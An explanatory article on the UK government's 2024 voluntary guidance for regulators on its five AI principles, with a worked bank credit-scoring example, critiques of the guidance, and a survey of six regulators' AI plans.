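# The UK's 2024 Guidance for Regulators on Its Five AI Principles

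## What the guidance is and why it binds no one

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the guidance document *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* on 6 February 2024. It contains suggestions for how the country's regulators, such as those for data protection, medicines and financial services, could deal with artificial intelligence (AI) in the fields they already supervise. The suggestions are based on five principles that ministers had set out a year earlier. Neither regulators nor companies have to follow the guidance.

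The UK has no general AI statute. It relies on existing laws in areas such as data protection, competition, product safety and employment, and on the regulators that enforce them, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In early December 2026 the government still had no timetable for a dedicated AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported.

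### The white paper's approach

The five principles come from a white paper, a document in which a UK government sets out policy, often before it legislates. Ministers presented the paper, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), to Parliament on 29 March 2023. Businesses had complained that a patchwork of laws governed AI and that they could not easily tell which ones applied to them. DSIT illustrated the complaint with an imaginary insurer that uses an algorithm to set premiums. Data protection law, equality law, consumer law and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 could all apply to the insurer, and there was little coordination across the system to help it navigate them.

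Ministers decided against new AI legislation for the time being. They also rejected a new, single AI regulator, which they thought would confuse matters and clash with the work of existing regulators. They argued that risk depends on what people use AI for. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. DSIT therefore avoided a rigid legal definition of AI and described it by two traits, adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptivity means that a trained system can find patterns and draw inferences its programmers did not foresee. Autonomy means that it can make decisions without a person's continuing control.

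Each existing regulator was to apply five principles within its own remit: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability, so that people know when firms use AI and how it reaches decisions; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning ways to challenge harmful decisions and have them put right. A remit is the sector, activities and organisations over which a regulator has legal powers. For example, Ofcom's remit includes broadcasting but not medical devices, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates.

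### What the guidance contains

DSIT had promised in the white paper to help regulators with this task, and the guidance was the first part of that help. DSIT aimed it mainly at regulators whose fields AI was already affecting and who might only just have begun to think about it. Others were further along. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had already published its own detailed guidance on AI, which DSIT listed in an annex.

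The document has three sections. One covers the framework as a whole and suggests that regulators publish what they are doing about AI, read what other regulators have issued, write joint guidance where remits overlap, and refer firms to technical standards. These standards are voluntary specifications agreed in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Another section takes the principles one at a time, mostly through suggestions and questions for the regulator to answer. The last covers how regulators might report their progress to the public. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, called much of this "meta-guidance" in February 2024, because it is advice on how to write guidance and contains little on what the principles require.

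The guidance defines three roles that it refers to throughout. An AI developer designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. An AI deployer uses or supplies an AI application to offer someone else a product or service. An AI end user is the person or organisation that uses, or is meant to use, that product or service. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company and runs it on loan applications, the software company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. The distinction matters legally because a regulator can hold a firm to account only if the firm is within its remit, and a financial regulator with powers over the bank may have none over the software company.

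DSIT had not yet worked out how regulators should deal with that problem, and left it to later guidance. It announced three phases, the first of which was the February document. Phase two, due by summer 2024, would add detail based on feedback. In phase three, which had no date, DSIT would work with regulators on tools and guidance that apply across remits. Sanchez-Graells doubted that regulators could gather much practical experience in the four to six months between phases one and two.

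Phase two was also supposed to explain what help regulators could expect from the central function, a team that DSIT was setting up within government. DSIT had said in the white paper that this team would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look for harms that fell between two regulators' remits, help regulators interpret the principles consistently, watch for new developments in the technology, and help innovators navigate the rules. It would also monitor whether the framework was working. It would not be a regulator itself, and DSIT left open whether an independent body should eventually take over.

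The following February, DSIT published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's response to its consultation on the white paper, alongside the guidance. DSIT said in the response that it had started building the team, recruiting specialists in risk, regulation, data science, engineering, economics and law to monitor risks. It planned to set up a steering committee of officials and regulators by spring, and to consult by then on the risk register and on a plan for monitoring the framework. It also promised £10 million for regulators' skills and tools, and a review of gaps in their powers.

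### What "voluntary" means

Some of the ways a government can press a regulator to act are much stronger than others. The 2024 guidance is not binding, so a regulator can read its principle of fairness and decide to do nothing about it.

A regulator that ignores a principle offered only as a suggestion breaks no law and does not have to explain why. A ministerial request has no legal force either, but it is addressed to named bodies and often has a deadline, so anyone can see who has failed to answer. In early 2024, for example, ministers asked a number of regulators to publish their approach to AI by 30 April.

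A duty to have due regard, by contrast, is law. The Equality Act 2010 contains one, the public sector equality duty, which the UK government's *Public Sector Equality Duty* (2023) explains. A public authority must properly consider certain aims, including eliminating unlawful discrimination, before and at the time it makes a decision. The authority decides how much weight to give them, and the duty does not dictate the result. In one of the government's illustrations, a council is closing libraries, and users argue in court that it has overlooked the effect on Asian residents. They lose because the council had compared the ethnicity of the library's users with that of library users elsewhere in the area and of the local population. A council that had never looked into the matter could have acted unlawfully. Under such a duty, the regulator in the example could still do nothing about fairness,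 provided it had properly considered the question first.

A binding rule removes that freedom. The same Equality Act prohibits discrimination in employment and the provision of services, and an employer who breaks the prohibition has no defence in having considered it carefully.

The guidance does not bind regulators. DSIT wrote that the principles are voluntary and that how regulators consider them is "ultimately at regulators' discretion". The advice on each principle is a list of things that regulators "could" do. The wording of the principles themselves also became weaker. Governance measures to oversee the supply and use of AI went from something that "should be in place" in the white paper to something that "could be put in place" in the guidance. DSIT was not always consistent, writing in one passage that all the principles "should be considered where feasible" and two sentences later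 that regulators "could consider" them all where feasible.

Some regulators take a technology-agnostic approach, meaning their rules concern conduct or outcomes and apply whatever technology a firm uses. DSIT also accepted that parts of the guidance might not apply to these regulators, as long as they were themselves satisfied that their rules dealt adequately with AI.

The guidance's voluntary status also explains why DSIT did not define "regulator". DSIT noted that many kinds of organisation perform regulatory functions, with different structures and degrees of independence, and that it was asking them to consider the guidance voluntarily, so it needed no standard definition. The annex of existing AI guidance even includes work by the Advertising Standards Authority, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body. A legal duty would have to specify whom it binds. The Equality Act, for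 example, lists almost 200 public authorities and categories of authority in a schedule, and extends its duty to other bodies when they exercise public functions.

DSIT stated that the principles do not supersede legislation, and regulators must still comply with the Human Rights Act 1998 and the statutes that give them their powers. A lender that refuses people loans because of their race breaks the Equality Act whether or not any regulator applies the guidance. DSIT had also said in the white paper that its non-statutory approach would create no new rights or routes to redress.

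### The duty that ministers put off

DSIT originally expected to follow a first period of voluntary use with a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, "when parliamentary time allows". Regulators would have had to show that they had taken account of each principle, but they could still have concluded that their sector needed no action. Some regulators had told DSIT that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles at all. This was a serious objection to a voluntary scheme, because regulators without that legal power could not apply the principles even if they wanted to. DSIT would not introduce the duty, however, if monitoring showed that the principles were working without it.

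The consultation drew 409 written responses. DSIT acknowledged that most of those who answered the question agreed that a duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates while leaving them flexibility. Nearly a quarter added that regulators would need more resources and skills to carry it out. Around a third wanted further statutory measures, and many of them suggested wider powers for regulators. Others warned that a rushed duty could disrupt regulation, innovation and trust, and recommended a review after a voluntary period. Ministers agreed with this last group. They still expected to introduce a duty, but would "not rush to legislate" and would first evaluate whether it was necessary and effective, partly by reading the plans they had asked regulators to publish. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *UK government's response to AI White Paper consultation* (2024), took this as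 confirmation that existing regulators would enforce the principles without new AI legislation for now.

Sanchez-Graells saw the guidance as a retreat from the white paper. On his reading, the white paper had let regulators decide how to implement the principles but left them little room to decide whether to do so, and a statutory duty was to follow if they failed. The guidance made engagement itself optional. Ministers had also set no date, such as two years on, for judging whether voluntary action had worked, and he thought that without one it would be very hard for anybody to press for the duty. He found the worry about haste hard to reconcile with the request for plans by 30 April, which gave regulators twelve weeks.

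The white paper partly supports him. In it, DSIT wrote that regulators "will be expected to" apply the principles and that it expected them to issue relevant guidance, which is plainly stronger language than "could consider". But DSIT also wrote that application would "initially be at the discretion of the regulators", so discretion was not new in 2024, and the white paper set no date for the duty. The change was one of emphasis, and it came as regulators were deciding how much effort to put into AI.

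Ministers had a substantial case for waiting. Regulators are independent and know their fields far better than a central department does. The principles can also conflict. To check whether an algorithm treats groups fairly, a firm may need sensitive personal data that privacy law discourages it from holding, and the right balance in hospitals may be wrong for banks. The technology was changing quickly, and ministers can revise non-statutory principles without going back to Parliament. They also worried about the effect on small firms, since most digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people. A government-commissioned review by Sir Patrick Vallance had warned that rushed attempts to regulate AI could stifle innovation. Several regulators were already acting without any duty to do so. The Competition and Markets Authority had reviewed foundation models, the large general-purpose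 models on which developers build many AI products, and the ICO had updated its guidance on fairness.

Existing regulators' expertise is a good reason to prefer them to a new regulator, but a weaker reason to keep the principles voluntary, because a duty to have due regard leaves the judgement with the regulator. DSIT had itself counted this among the duty's strengths. The fear of burdening firms is also a somewhat indirect reason, since the duty would have fallen on regulators. The better argument was that ministers did not yet know which regulators lacked the powers or staff to act, and a duty to consider fairness achieves little at a regulator where nobody can examine an algorithm.

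But that was an argument for delaying the duty, and it depended on someone finding out whether the duty was needed. DSIT had made the duty conditional on the results of monitoring in March 2023, but eleven months later it was still developing the monitoring plan.

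## The five principles as the guidance explains them

DSIT defined each principle and listed technical standards for four of the five, alongside its suggestions and "key questions" for regulators. This section illustrates the principles with the bank that buys a credit-scoring model from a software company, runs it on a loan application and refuses the loan. At least three regulators could take an interest: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how banks treat customers; the ICO, because the model uses personal data; and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the Equality Act.

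### Safety, security and robustness

AI systems should work in a "robust, secure and safe way" from design to decommissioning, and their risks should be continually identified, assessed and managed. The UK government's white paper explained that ministers had combined safety, security and robustness because the ideas overlap. The three terms still describe different failures. A diagnostic tool that misses tumours is unsafe even if nobody has hacked it. It is insecure if an attacker can tamper with it or steal patients' data, and it lacks robustness if it stops working reliably when a hospital changes its scanners.

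DSIT did not define safety, security and robustness separately. It suggested that regulators do so, and one of its key questions is "How do you describe AI safety, security and robustness in your remit?" Another is how large the safety risk from AI is in that remit. Regulators could also explain to firms how to assess risks, encourage them to test their systems and share the results with buyers, and refer them to the National Cyber Security Centre's principles for secure machine learning. Firms could consider how criminals might misuse their products, for example to commit fraud.

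A credit model is unlikely to injure anyone, so questions about the bank would mostly concern security and robustness. The FCA's rules, set out in its Handbook, require banks to have adequate systems and controls, so the FCA could ask how the bank tested the model and whether it still predicts defaults after a sharp rise in interest rates. The ICO could ask how the bank protects applicants' data under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR). DSIT did not say in the guidance whether safety includes financial harm, so neither regulator could tell from it whether a wrongly refused loan counts as a safety problem.

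### Appropriate transparency and explainability

The guidance says AI systems should be "appropriately transparent and explainable", which adds little to the principle's name. The UK government's earlier white paper distinguishes the two ideas better. Transparency means giving the relevant people appropriate information about a system, such as when and why a firm uses it. Explainability is the extent to which those people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. If a bank tells applicants that it uses software to score their applications, it has been transparent about the software but has not explained any particular refusal.

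DSIT considered the transparency and explainability principle necessary for the other four. A regulator cannot check a model for discrimination, or work out who is accountable for it, without information about its inputs and outputs. Applicants who do not know that a model scored them are unlikely to contest the score.

However, DSIT warned that a high level of transparency, or certain forms of it, could increase security risks. It gave no example, but if a bank published the exact thresholds in its credit-scoring model, fraudsters could write applications that passed them. Telling one refused applicant which factors counted against her would reveal much less.

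DSIT suggested that regulators encourage firms to tell people when AI affects them and to explain its purpose and workings as simply as possible. Regulators could also use existing powers to require information from firms, for instance through product labels. DSIT listed the appropriate level of transparency for different systems as a key question for regulators to answer. The UK government had noted in the white paper that the answer depends on the audience. An engineer testing a self-driving car needs to understand its decisions in detail, while a passenger needs to know only enough to use it safely. The government also conceded that it is not always possible to explain an AI system's logic intelligibly, and that human decisions may be no easier to explain.

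Data protection law is more specific about the loan, at least if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (March 2026) uses a loan as an example. An applicant might need to know which data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. A general privacy notice is not enough, because the explanation has to concern that applicant's case. The bank must understand the rules or factors behind the decision well enough to explain them.

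It may be unable to do so if the software company treats the model's workings as a trade secret. Buying the model does not excuse it, because the draft also covers tools from outside vendors (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). DSIT suggested that developers give deployers clear information about how their systems work, but only where the developers fall within a regulator's remit.

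### Fairness

Under the fairness principle, AI systems should not undermine people's or organisations' legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or "create unfair market outcomes". Everyone involved in a system should consider descriptions of fairness that suit its use and the relevant law. DSIT suggested that regulators publish such descriptions, after consulting end users and ethics researchers where appropriate, and help firms assess and reduce bias. AI might need closer inspection than human decision-makers, because one biased system can make very many decisions. The key questions for regulators are how they would describe a fair outcome in their remit and what evidence they would need to check for one.

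Bias is a narrower idea than fairness. A model is biased if it systematically skews results, for example by overestimating the risk of lending to women. A lender using a model with no such skew can still treat people unfairly, say by refusing applicants over outdated records they cannot correct. DSIT acknowledged that fairness includes procedure as well as bias, and wrote that there is no single description of fairness.

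Reasonable descriptions of fairness can conflict. Suppose that 10% of applicants from one ethnic group and 20% from another would default on a loan, and that the bank's model predicts every default correctly. If the bank refuses only those who would default, it approves 90% of the first group and 80% of the second. To approve 90% of both, it would have to lend to half of the second group's future defaulters while refusing all of the first group's. The bank therefore cannot both treat people of equal risk equally and approve both groups at the same rate, and DSIT did not say which of these is fair.

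Under existing law, each regulator has a different question to ask, and an answer that satisfies one may not satisfy the others. Under the Equality Act, the EHRC could ask whether the model puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the bank can justify this as a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, such as avoiding bad loans. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, so the FCA could ask how refused applicants fare. The ICO could ask whether the bank processes personal data fairly under the UK GDPR.

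DSIT recommended joint descriptions of fairness where remits overlap, but did not say whose view should prevail if regulators disagreed. The only EHRC guidance in the annex to DSIT's guidance concerns public bodies and the public sector equality duty, which would not ordinarily apply to a private bank's lending.

### Accountability and governance

The accountability and governance principle calls for measures to oversee the supply and use of AI, with clear lines of accountability across a system's life. DSIT suggested that regulators set clear expectations for firms' internal governance and explain which existing laws apply to whom. Firms could show they meet those expectations by documenting key decisions and allowing audits.

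Accountability in this sense differs from legal liability, under which the law can make someone pay compensation or a penalty. The software company could keep excellent records and welcome auditors even if no regulator could fine it. DSIT described accountability as the expectation that AI developers "could adopt appropriate governance measures". The white paper had applied the expectation to organisations and individuals generally, so the newer wording singles out developers, who fall outside many regulators' remits.

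If the model is unfair because of flawed training data, the software company is probably best placed to fix it. The white paper aimed to give legal responsibility to whoever could best identify and reduce a risk. But the software company may be outside the FCA's remit. DSIT accepted that regulators confined to one sector might be able to hold only deployers legally responsible. It suggested that these regulators encourage deployers to choose suppliers carefully, and that they use non-statutory measures to promote accountability among developers.

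The FCA could ask the bank what checks it had made on its supplier, whether its contract let it inspect the model, and who had to correct faults. This is sensible where the deployer has bargaining power. A large bank may be able to insist on audit rights, but a small lender that builds on a leading AI company's general-purpose model may have to accept the standard terms. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, has pointed out that such models make responsibility harder to allocate because a single model supports many uses.

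In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to identify risks.

The economy-wide remits of the ICO and EHRC only partly solve the problem. Data protection law applies to controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and to processors, who handle it for them. If the bank runs the model on its own computers and the software company never handles personal data, the company may be neither. The Equality Act applies to the bank as a provider of services, but it applies to suppliers in narrower circumstances, such as when they knowingly help a customer to discriminate. All three regulators might therefore find it easiest to pursue the bank for a fault in the software company's model.

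Ministers had thought it too early to change who was liable. The UK government argued in the white paper that businesses that only use AI might avoid adopting it if the law gave them too much responsibility. It also argued that putting too much on the developers of foundation models would hamper innovation, because other companies use those models in so many ways. Both concerns are reasonable, but they left regulators without an answer about who should be responsible. One of DSIT's key questions is where responsibility for AI outcomes sits in a regulator's remit. The FCA could answer it for the bank, but for a company outside its remit it would have to wait for DSIT's later guidance.

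### Contestability and redress

Under the UK government's white paper definition of contestability and redress, users, affected third parties and others involved in an AI system should, where appropriate, be able to contest a decision or outcome that is harmful or "creates material risk of harm". Contesting a decision means challenging it to seek a different result. Redress means putting right the harm the decision caused, for instance through compensation. A loan applicant might persuade a bank to reverse its refusal, for example, but receive no compensation for a house purchase that fell through in the meantime.

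DSIT made only two suggestions on contestability and redress. Regulators could encourage firms to tell people how they can already challenge decisions, and they could point out that such challenges depend on transparency. The key questions are whether existing routes for challenging decisions suit AI and whether people have the information they need to use them, including that AI informed the decision.

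The law on automated decisions has changed since DSIT published the guidance. At that time, a firm could make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if it was entering into a contract, the law authorised the decision, or the person had given explicit consent. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* criticised plans to relax these limits, but Parliament relaxed them in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that since 5 February 2026 firms can generally make such decisions if they provide safeguards, and that the change is not retroactive. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health or ethnicity.

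The bank must now tell the applicant about the decision and let her put her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the human reviewer needs the authority to change the decision, and random spot checks by staff do not count. The bank has a month to act on her request, or up to three months if the case is complex.

These rights apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the original decision. If a loan officer had properly considered the model's score alongside other evidence and then refused the loan, the applicant would have no right to human intervention under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The principle is wider because it covers any harmful outcome of AI, even if a person made the final decision. It could have been most useful in such cases, but DSIT only directed regulators to existing routes. The applicant could complain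 to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation, or bring a discrimination claim in court, which the EHRC can support. A statutory regime for data protection complaints also began on 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

The ICO's rules will have more force than anything DSIT wrote on this principle. Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Digital Watch, *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*). Courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, as will the ICO when it enforces the law, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The consultation on the draft guidance, which the ICO (2026) opened in March, closed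 on 29 May. In mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming.

### Technical standards and unanswered questions

DSIT listed 15 standards under individual principles and marked six of them as still under development. ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have since published at least five of the six. A seventh, from the engineering body IEEE, was also a draft in February 2024, as shown by the "P" for "project" in its number. DSIT also named two general standards, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation and ISO/IEC 22989 on terminology.

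| Principle | Finished standards in February 2024 | Drafts in February 2024 and what became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | ISO/IEC 23894 (risk management); TR 5469 (functional safety); TR 29119-11 (testing) | ISO/IEC TS 8200 (controllability): published 2024 |
| Transparency and explainability | IEEE 7001 (transparency of autonomous systems) | ISO/IEC TS 6254 (explainability): published 2025; ISO/IEC 12792 (types of transparency information): published 2025 |
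| Fairness | ISO/IEC TR 24027 (bias); IEEE 7000 (ethics in system design) | IEEE P7003 (algorithmic bias): published as IEEE 7003-2024; ISO/IEC 17866 (ethical and societal concerns): only a preliminary work item in 2024 |
| Accountability and governance | ISO/IEC 38507 (governance of AI); ISO/IEC 25059 (quality) | ISO/IEC 42005 (impact assessment): published 2025; ISO/IEC 42006 (bodies that audit AI management): published 2025 |
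| Contestability and redress | None | None |

Sanchez-Graells argued that this reliance on standards would transfer regulatory power to the organisations that write them. He expected regulators with little technical expertise to treat the listed standards as their starting point. Because industry leads much of the standards-writing, the result would be self-regulation that looked like public oversight. He also thought DSIT should have assessed the standards centrally, because otherwise each regulator would have to repeat the work and they might reach conflicting conclusions.

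DSIT had anticipated part of this. It wrote that the guidance was "not an endorsement of any specific standard", that regulators "know their remits best" and should judge what suited their situation, and that they did not have to prescribe any standard to firms. That is a good reply for a standard on functional safety, which matters more for medical devices than for credit scoring. It is weaker for general standards, because the FCA and EHRC gain little by each working out what a technical report on bias covers and leaves out. The freedom to reject a standard also does not help a regulator that has nobody able to assess it.

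Still, "self-regulation" is too strong a term for the loan example, because a bank that follows every listed standard on bias but discriminates unlawfully breaks the Equality Act. Seven of the 15 standards were also unfinished, so regulators could not yet rely on the final versions.

Sanchez-Graells also complained that DSIT had treated the principles unevenly, developing those that have standards more fully, especially safety and accountability. DSIT did make six suggestions on each of those two, which have four standards each, and only two on contestability, which has none. But fairness also has four standards and received only three suggestions, while transparency has three standards and received five. The availability of standards therefore cannot fully explain the differences.

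He was right that the fairness standards concern only bias and ethics. However, the list does not support his claim that DSIT emphasised explainability over transparency, because two of the three standards are mainly about transparency.

His criticism of the legal content on fairness is stronger. DSIT wrote that regulators' guidance "could also consider relevant law", as if this were optional, and gave regulators' own responsibilities under the Equality Act as an example. But the loan applicant needs the bank to comply. The UK government had been clearer in the white paper, where it expected regulators to consider whether AI systems themselves produced discriminatory outcomes.

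The guidance also contains many questions and almost no answers, as Sanchez-Graells objected. Leaving questions open is defensible on fair lending, because the FCA knows more about it than DSIT does, but not on developers' responsibility or disagreements between regulators, because no single regulator can settle those.

In places, DSIT gave regulators less detail in the guidance than the white paper had. An annex to the white paper listed the kinds of information that firms might have to provide about an AI system, including its training data and its logic. The UK government also said there that regulators would need to consider requiring firms to justify to the people affected any decision with legal or similarly significant effects. DSIT did not repeat this point in the guidance, though it would have been directly relevant to the refused applicant.

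## The AI plans that regulators published

An AI plan is a regulator's public account of how it deals with AI. In the last part of the guidance, DSIT encouraged every regulator to publish one and listed eight things a plan could cover, including how the regulator's statutes apply to AI, what it had done about the five principles, what guidance it had issued, which risks it was working on and where its remit overlapped with others. A regulator could also set out its plans for the next twelve months and describe its capability, if possible with the number of staff working on AI, the budget and the skills it needed.

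### What ministers asked for

The ministers' letters contained almost the same list, but they went to named regulators and set a deadline of 30 April 2024. Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, and Kemi Badenoch, then the business secretary, wrote to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on 14 February (Donelan and Badenoch, 2024, *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State*). They said that people who had commented on the white paper wanted to be sure regulators were taking AI's risks seriously. They also accepted that the CMA, as an independent regulator, was best placed to decide what its update contained, and said it could refer to material it had already published. A regulator could therefore meet the deadline without including its staff numbers, its budget or anything else on the list.

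The letters went to the CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom, which make up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), and to other regulators responsible for healthcare, finance, education and human rights, according to the UK government's *Request for regulators to publish an update on their strategic approach* (2024). The government called these regulators an initial set and encouraged all others to consider publishing an update too.

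In an annex to the guidance, DSIT listed nine AI publications that eight bodies had already produced. The ICO had published guidance on AI and data protection and, with the Alan Turing Institute, on explaining AI decisions. Ofcom had told broadcasters how its rules apply to deepfakes. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and social care in England, had reported on machine learning in diagnostic services, and the Office for Product Safety and Standards had studied who should be liable when AI makes a product unsafe. The other four came from the CMA, the EHRC, the MHRA and the Advertising Standards Authority. DSIT did not match any of the nine to the principle of contestability and redress.

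### The thirteen plans

*Regulators' strategic approaches to AI*, which the UK government published on 1 May 2024, links to thirteen regulators' plans. Eight of the thirteen had nothing in DSIT's annex, although two of the eight, the FCA and the Bank of England, had published a joint discussion paper on AI in 2022.

Seven of the plans came from regulators for which AI raises different problems. The CMA had begun a market investigation into cloud services, on which many AI companies depend. The Health and Safety Executive enforces workplace safety law, so it has to consider robots that work beside people. The Legal Services Board oversees the bodies that regulate solicitors and barristers in England and Wales, and some of these lawyers now draft documents with AI. The Office for Nuclear Regulation is mainly concerned with whether an operator can show that software is safe enough for a nuclear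 site. Ofsted inspects schools and children's services in England, where staff and pupils may use chatbots. Ofgem regulates gas and electricity markets, in which suppliers could use AI to forecast demand or set prices. Ofqual regulates exams and qualifications in England and has to deal with cheating and automated marking.

Ofcom (2024) published the first of the other six plans on 26 March. Sam Woods and Sarah Breeden, two deputy governors of the Bank of England, replied to ministers on 22 April. Their reply (Woods and Breeden, 2024) covered both the Bank and its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers. The FCA's *AI Update* appeared in the same round. Sidley's *ICO Publishes Its Strategic Approach to Regulating AI* reported that the ICO published its plan on 30 April. The EHRC published on the same day, and the MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of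 medical products* (2024) is also dated 30 April.

| Regulator | Main powers | Match with the five principles | Risks or priorities | Staff or money | Work planned for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023; telecoms and broadcasting law; competition powers shared with the CMA | Compared them with the outcomes it seeks in online safety | Synthetic media; personalisation; network security | About 60 AI experts | Online safety codes; research on detecting synthetic media |
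| Bank of England | Rules on the soundness of banks and insurers; supervision of payment systems | Matched rules to three; left fairness and redress mainly to others | Herding in markets; cyber risk; shared suppliers | 82 data scientists, plus 10 in market infrastructure | Survey of firms; study of financial stability; possible AI consortium |
| FCA | Handbook rules, including the Consumer Duty | Listed existing rules under all five | Biased or excluding decisions; dependence on Big Tech | Over 75 data scientists recruited | Survey with the Bank; deepfake research; possible AI sandbox |
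| ICO | UK GDPR; Data Protection Act 2018 | Data protection law has its own principles of fairness, transparency, security and accountability | AI in biometrics; children's privacy; online tracking | Existing sandbox and advice services | Consultations on generative AI and biometrics; updated AI guidance |
| MHRA | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Matched current and planned rules to all five | Bias; misuse of devices; cyber security | About 3 full-time staff on AI devices, rising to 7.5 | AI Airlock pilot; two pieces of guidance; stricter incident reporting |
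| EHRC | Equality Acts 2006 and 2010; Human Rights Act 1998 | Sought a leading role on fairness | Discrimination; breaches of human rights | No extra money from government | Digital exclusion; AI in recruitment; police facial recognition |

The wording of DSIT's guidance had little influence on some of these documents. Ofcom, the FCA and the MHRA quoted the stronger version of the accountability principle, in which governance measures "should" be in place, and only the Bank used the guidance's weaker "could".

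### Existing rules or new ones

The two financial regulators concluded that their existing rules were broadly adequate. The FCA argued that its rules on conduct, outsourcing and governance already cover many of AI's risks because those risks are not unique to AI. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, for example, a named executive is responsible for each part of a large bank's business, including its use of AI, and can face enforcement action for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. In 2022 the FCA and the Bank had asked whether firms should also have a senior manager specifically for AI, and respondents thought the existing arrangements were enough.

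The regulators' existing rules matched the transparency principle less closely. The FCA acknowledged that its rules do not specifically address whether AI systems are transparent or explainable. It relied on firms' general duties to deal openly with customers and give them the information they need. Under the Bank's principles on model risk, due to take effect in May 2024, banks are expected to oversee complex models more closely, and a lack of explainability counts towards complexity. But the principles do not require banks to make their models explainable, and Woods and Breeden left banks to define the term. The principles applied to only 23 of the roughly 1,330 firms the PRA supervised, though these 23 made up a large part of the banking sector. Woods and Breeden also conceded that about ten pieces of regulation touched on how large banks govern their data, with no overarching requirements.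 These are sizeable gaps, but both regulators considered the framework adequate and promised to keep it under review.

Both plans also pointed to a way to regulate some AI developers outside a financial regulator's remit. The regulators were consulting on a regime for critical third parties, meaning suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. If the Treasury designated an AI supplier as critical, the regulators could impose requirements on it directly. This would help if most banks came to rely on the same model, but it would not cover a small software company that sells a credit-scoring model to a few lenders. The FCA also worried that large technology companies could offer partnerships to financial firms on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis.

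The MHRA, by contrast, planned new rules. Many AI products were in the lowest risk class of medical devices, which manufacturers can sell without an independent assessment. The MHRA intended to move many of these products into higher classes, where they would face more scrutiny. It also wanted to introduce "predetermined change control plans", optional at first, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will modify an AI model after sale and check the effects. The MHRA linked these plans to contestability and redress, but tracing changes to a model does not by itself give a patient a way to challenge its diagnosis.

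None of this was a response to the guidance. The law firm Burges Salmon (2024) noted that the MHRA's plan built on an existing programme and announced no new reforms.

Ofcom was also preparing new rules under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires online services to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content, which could include child sexual abuse images made with AI. Ofcom had published draft codes on this the previous November. It had an advantage over the FCA because some of the companies it regulates under the Act are at the forefront of AI development.

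The ICO planned to update its AI guidance, according to Freeths' *EHRC and ICO plans for 2024/25*. It had also chosen AI in biometric technologies as one of three priorities for the year, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI update*.

### Fairness under different powers

The plans gave the principle of fairness several meanings. The FCA drew its meaning mainly from the Consumer Duty. A firm whose AI embeds bias and produces worse outcomes for some groups may not be acting in good faith towards them, unless it can justify the differences objectively. The FCA also warned that firms using AI to assess risk might exclude some customers from the market.

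Woods and Breeden considered fairness more relevant to the FCA, which has an objective to protect consumers. Where fairness was relevant to a firm's soundness, they expected the firm to set and justify its own definition. DSIT had asked regulators how they would describe a fair outcome in their remits, and the Bank in effect left firms to answer. That is reasonable for a supervisor whose main job is to keep banks solvent. But both regulators supervise large lenders, so a lender could use its own definition of fairness with the Bank and still have to satisfy the FCA's Consumer Duty.

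Fairness had more than one meaning even within Ofcom. In online safety, Ofcom connected it with users' control over what they see and whom they interact with. In telecoms, it worried that companies could use AI to set a different price for each customer, which might require it to use its competition or consumer powers. In broadcasting, it had reminded companies that the existing code's fairness rules apply to synthetic media.

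The MHRA was concerned with whether devices work for everyone. An independent review led by Dame Margaret Whitehead had warned that bias in AI could harm women, ethnic minorities and disadvantaged groups. The MHRA encouraged manufacturers to consult ISO/IEC TR 24027, the technical report on bias that DSIT had listed under fairness. Of the six regulators, only the MHRA, and possibly the ICO and the EHRC, recommended a standard from DSIT's list in their plans. Because manufacturers have to meet legal requirements before they sell a device, the MHRA's rules can also prevent harm.

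The EHRC often becomes involved only after someone has been harmed. It had funded the case of Pa Edrissa Manjang, an Uber Eats driver who alleged that the facial recognition checks in his work app were racially discriminatory and had stopped him from getting work. According to Slaughter and May's *Equality in AI*, he received a financial settlement, but this left open whether the checks broke the law. The EHRC saw itself as the natural leader on fairness because the principle refers to legal rights and discrimination. It wanted to work with other regulators so that they all took equality into account.

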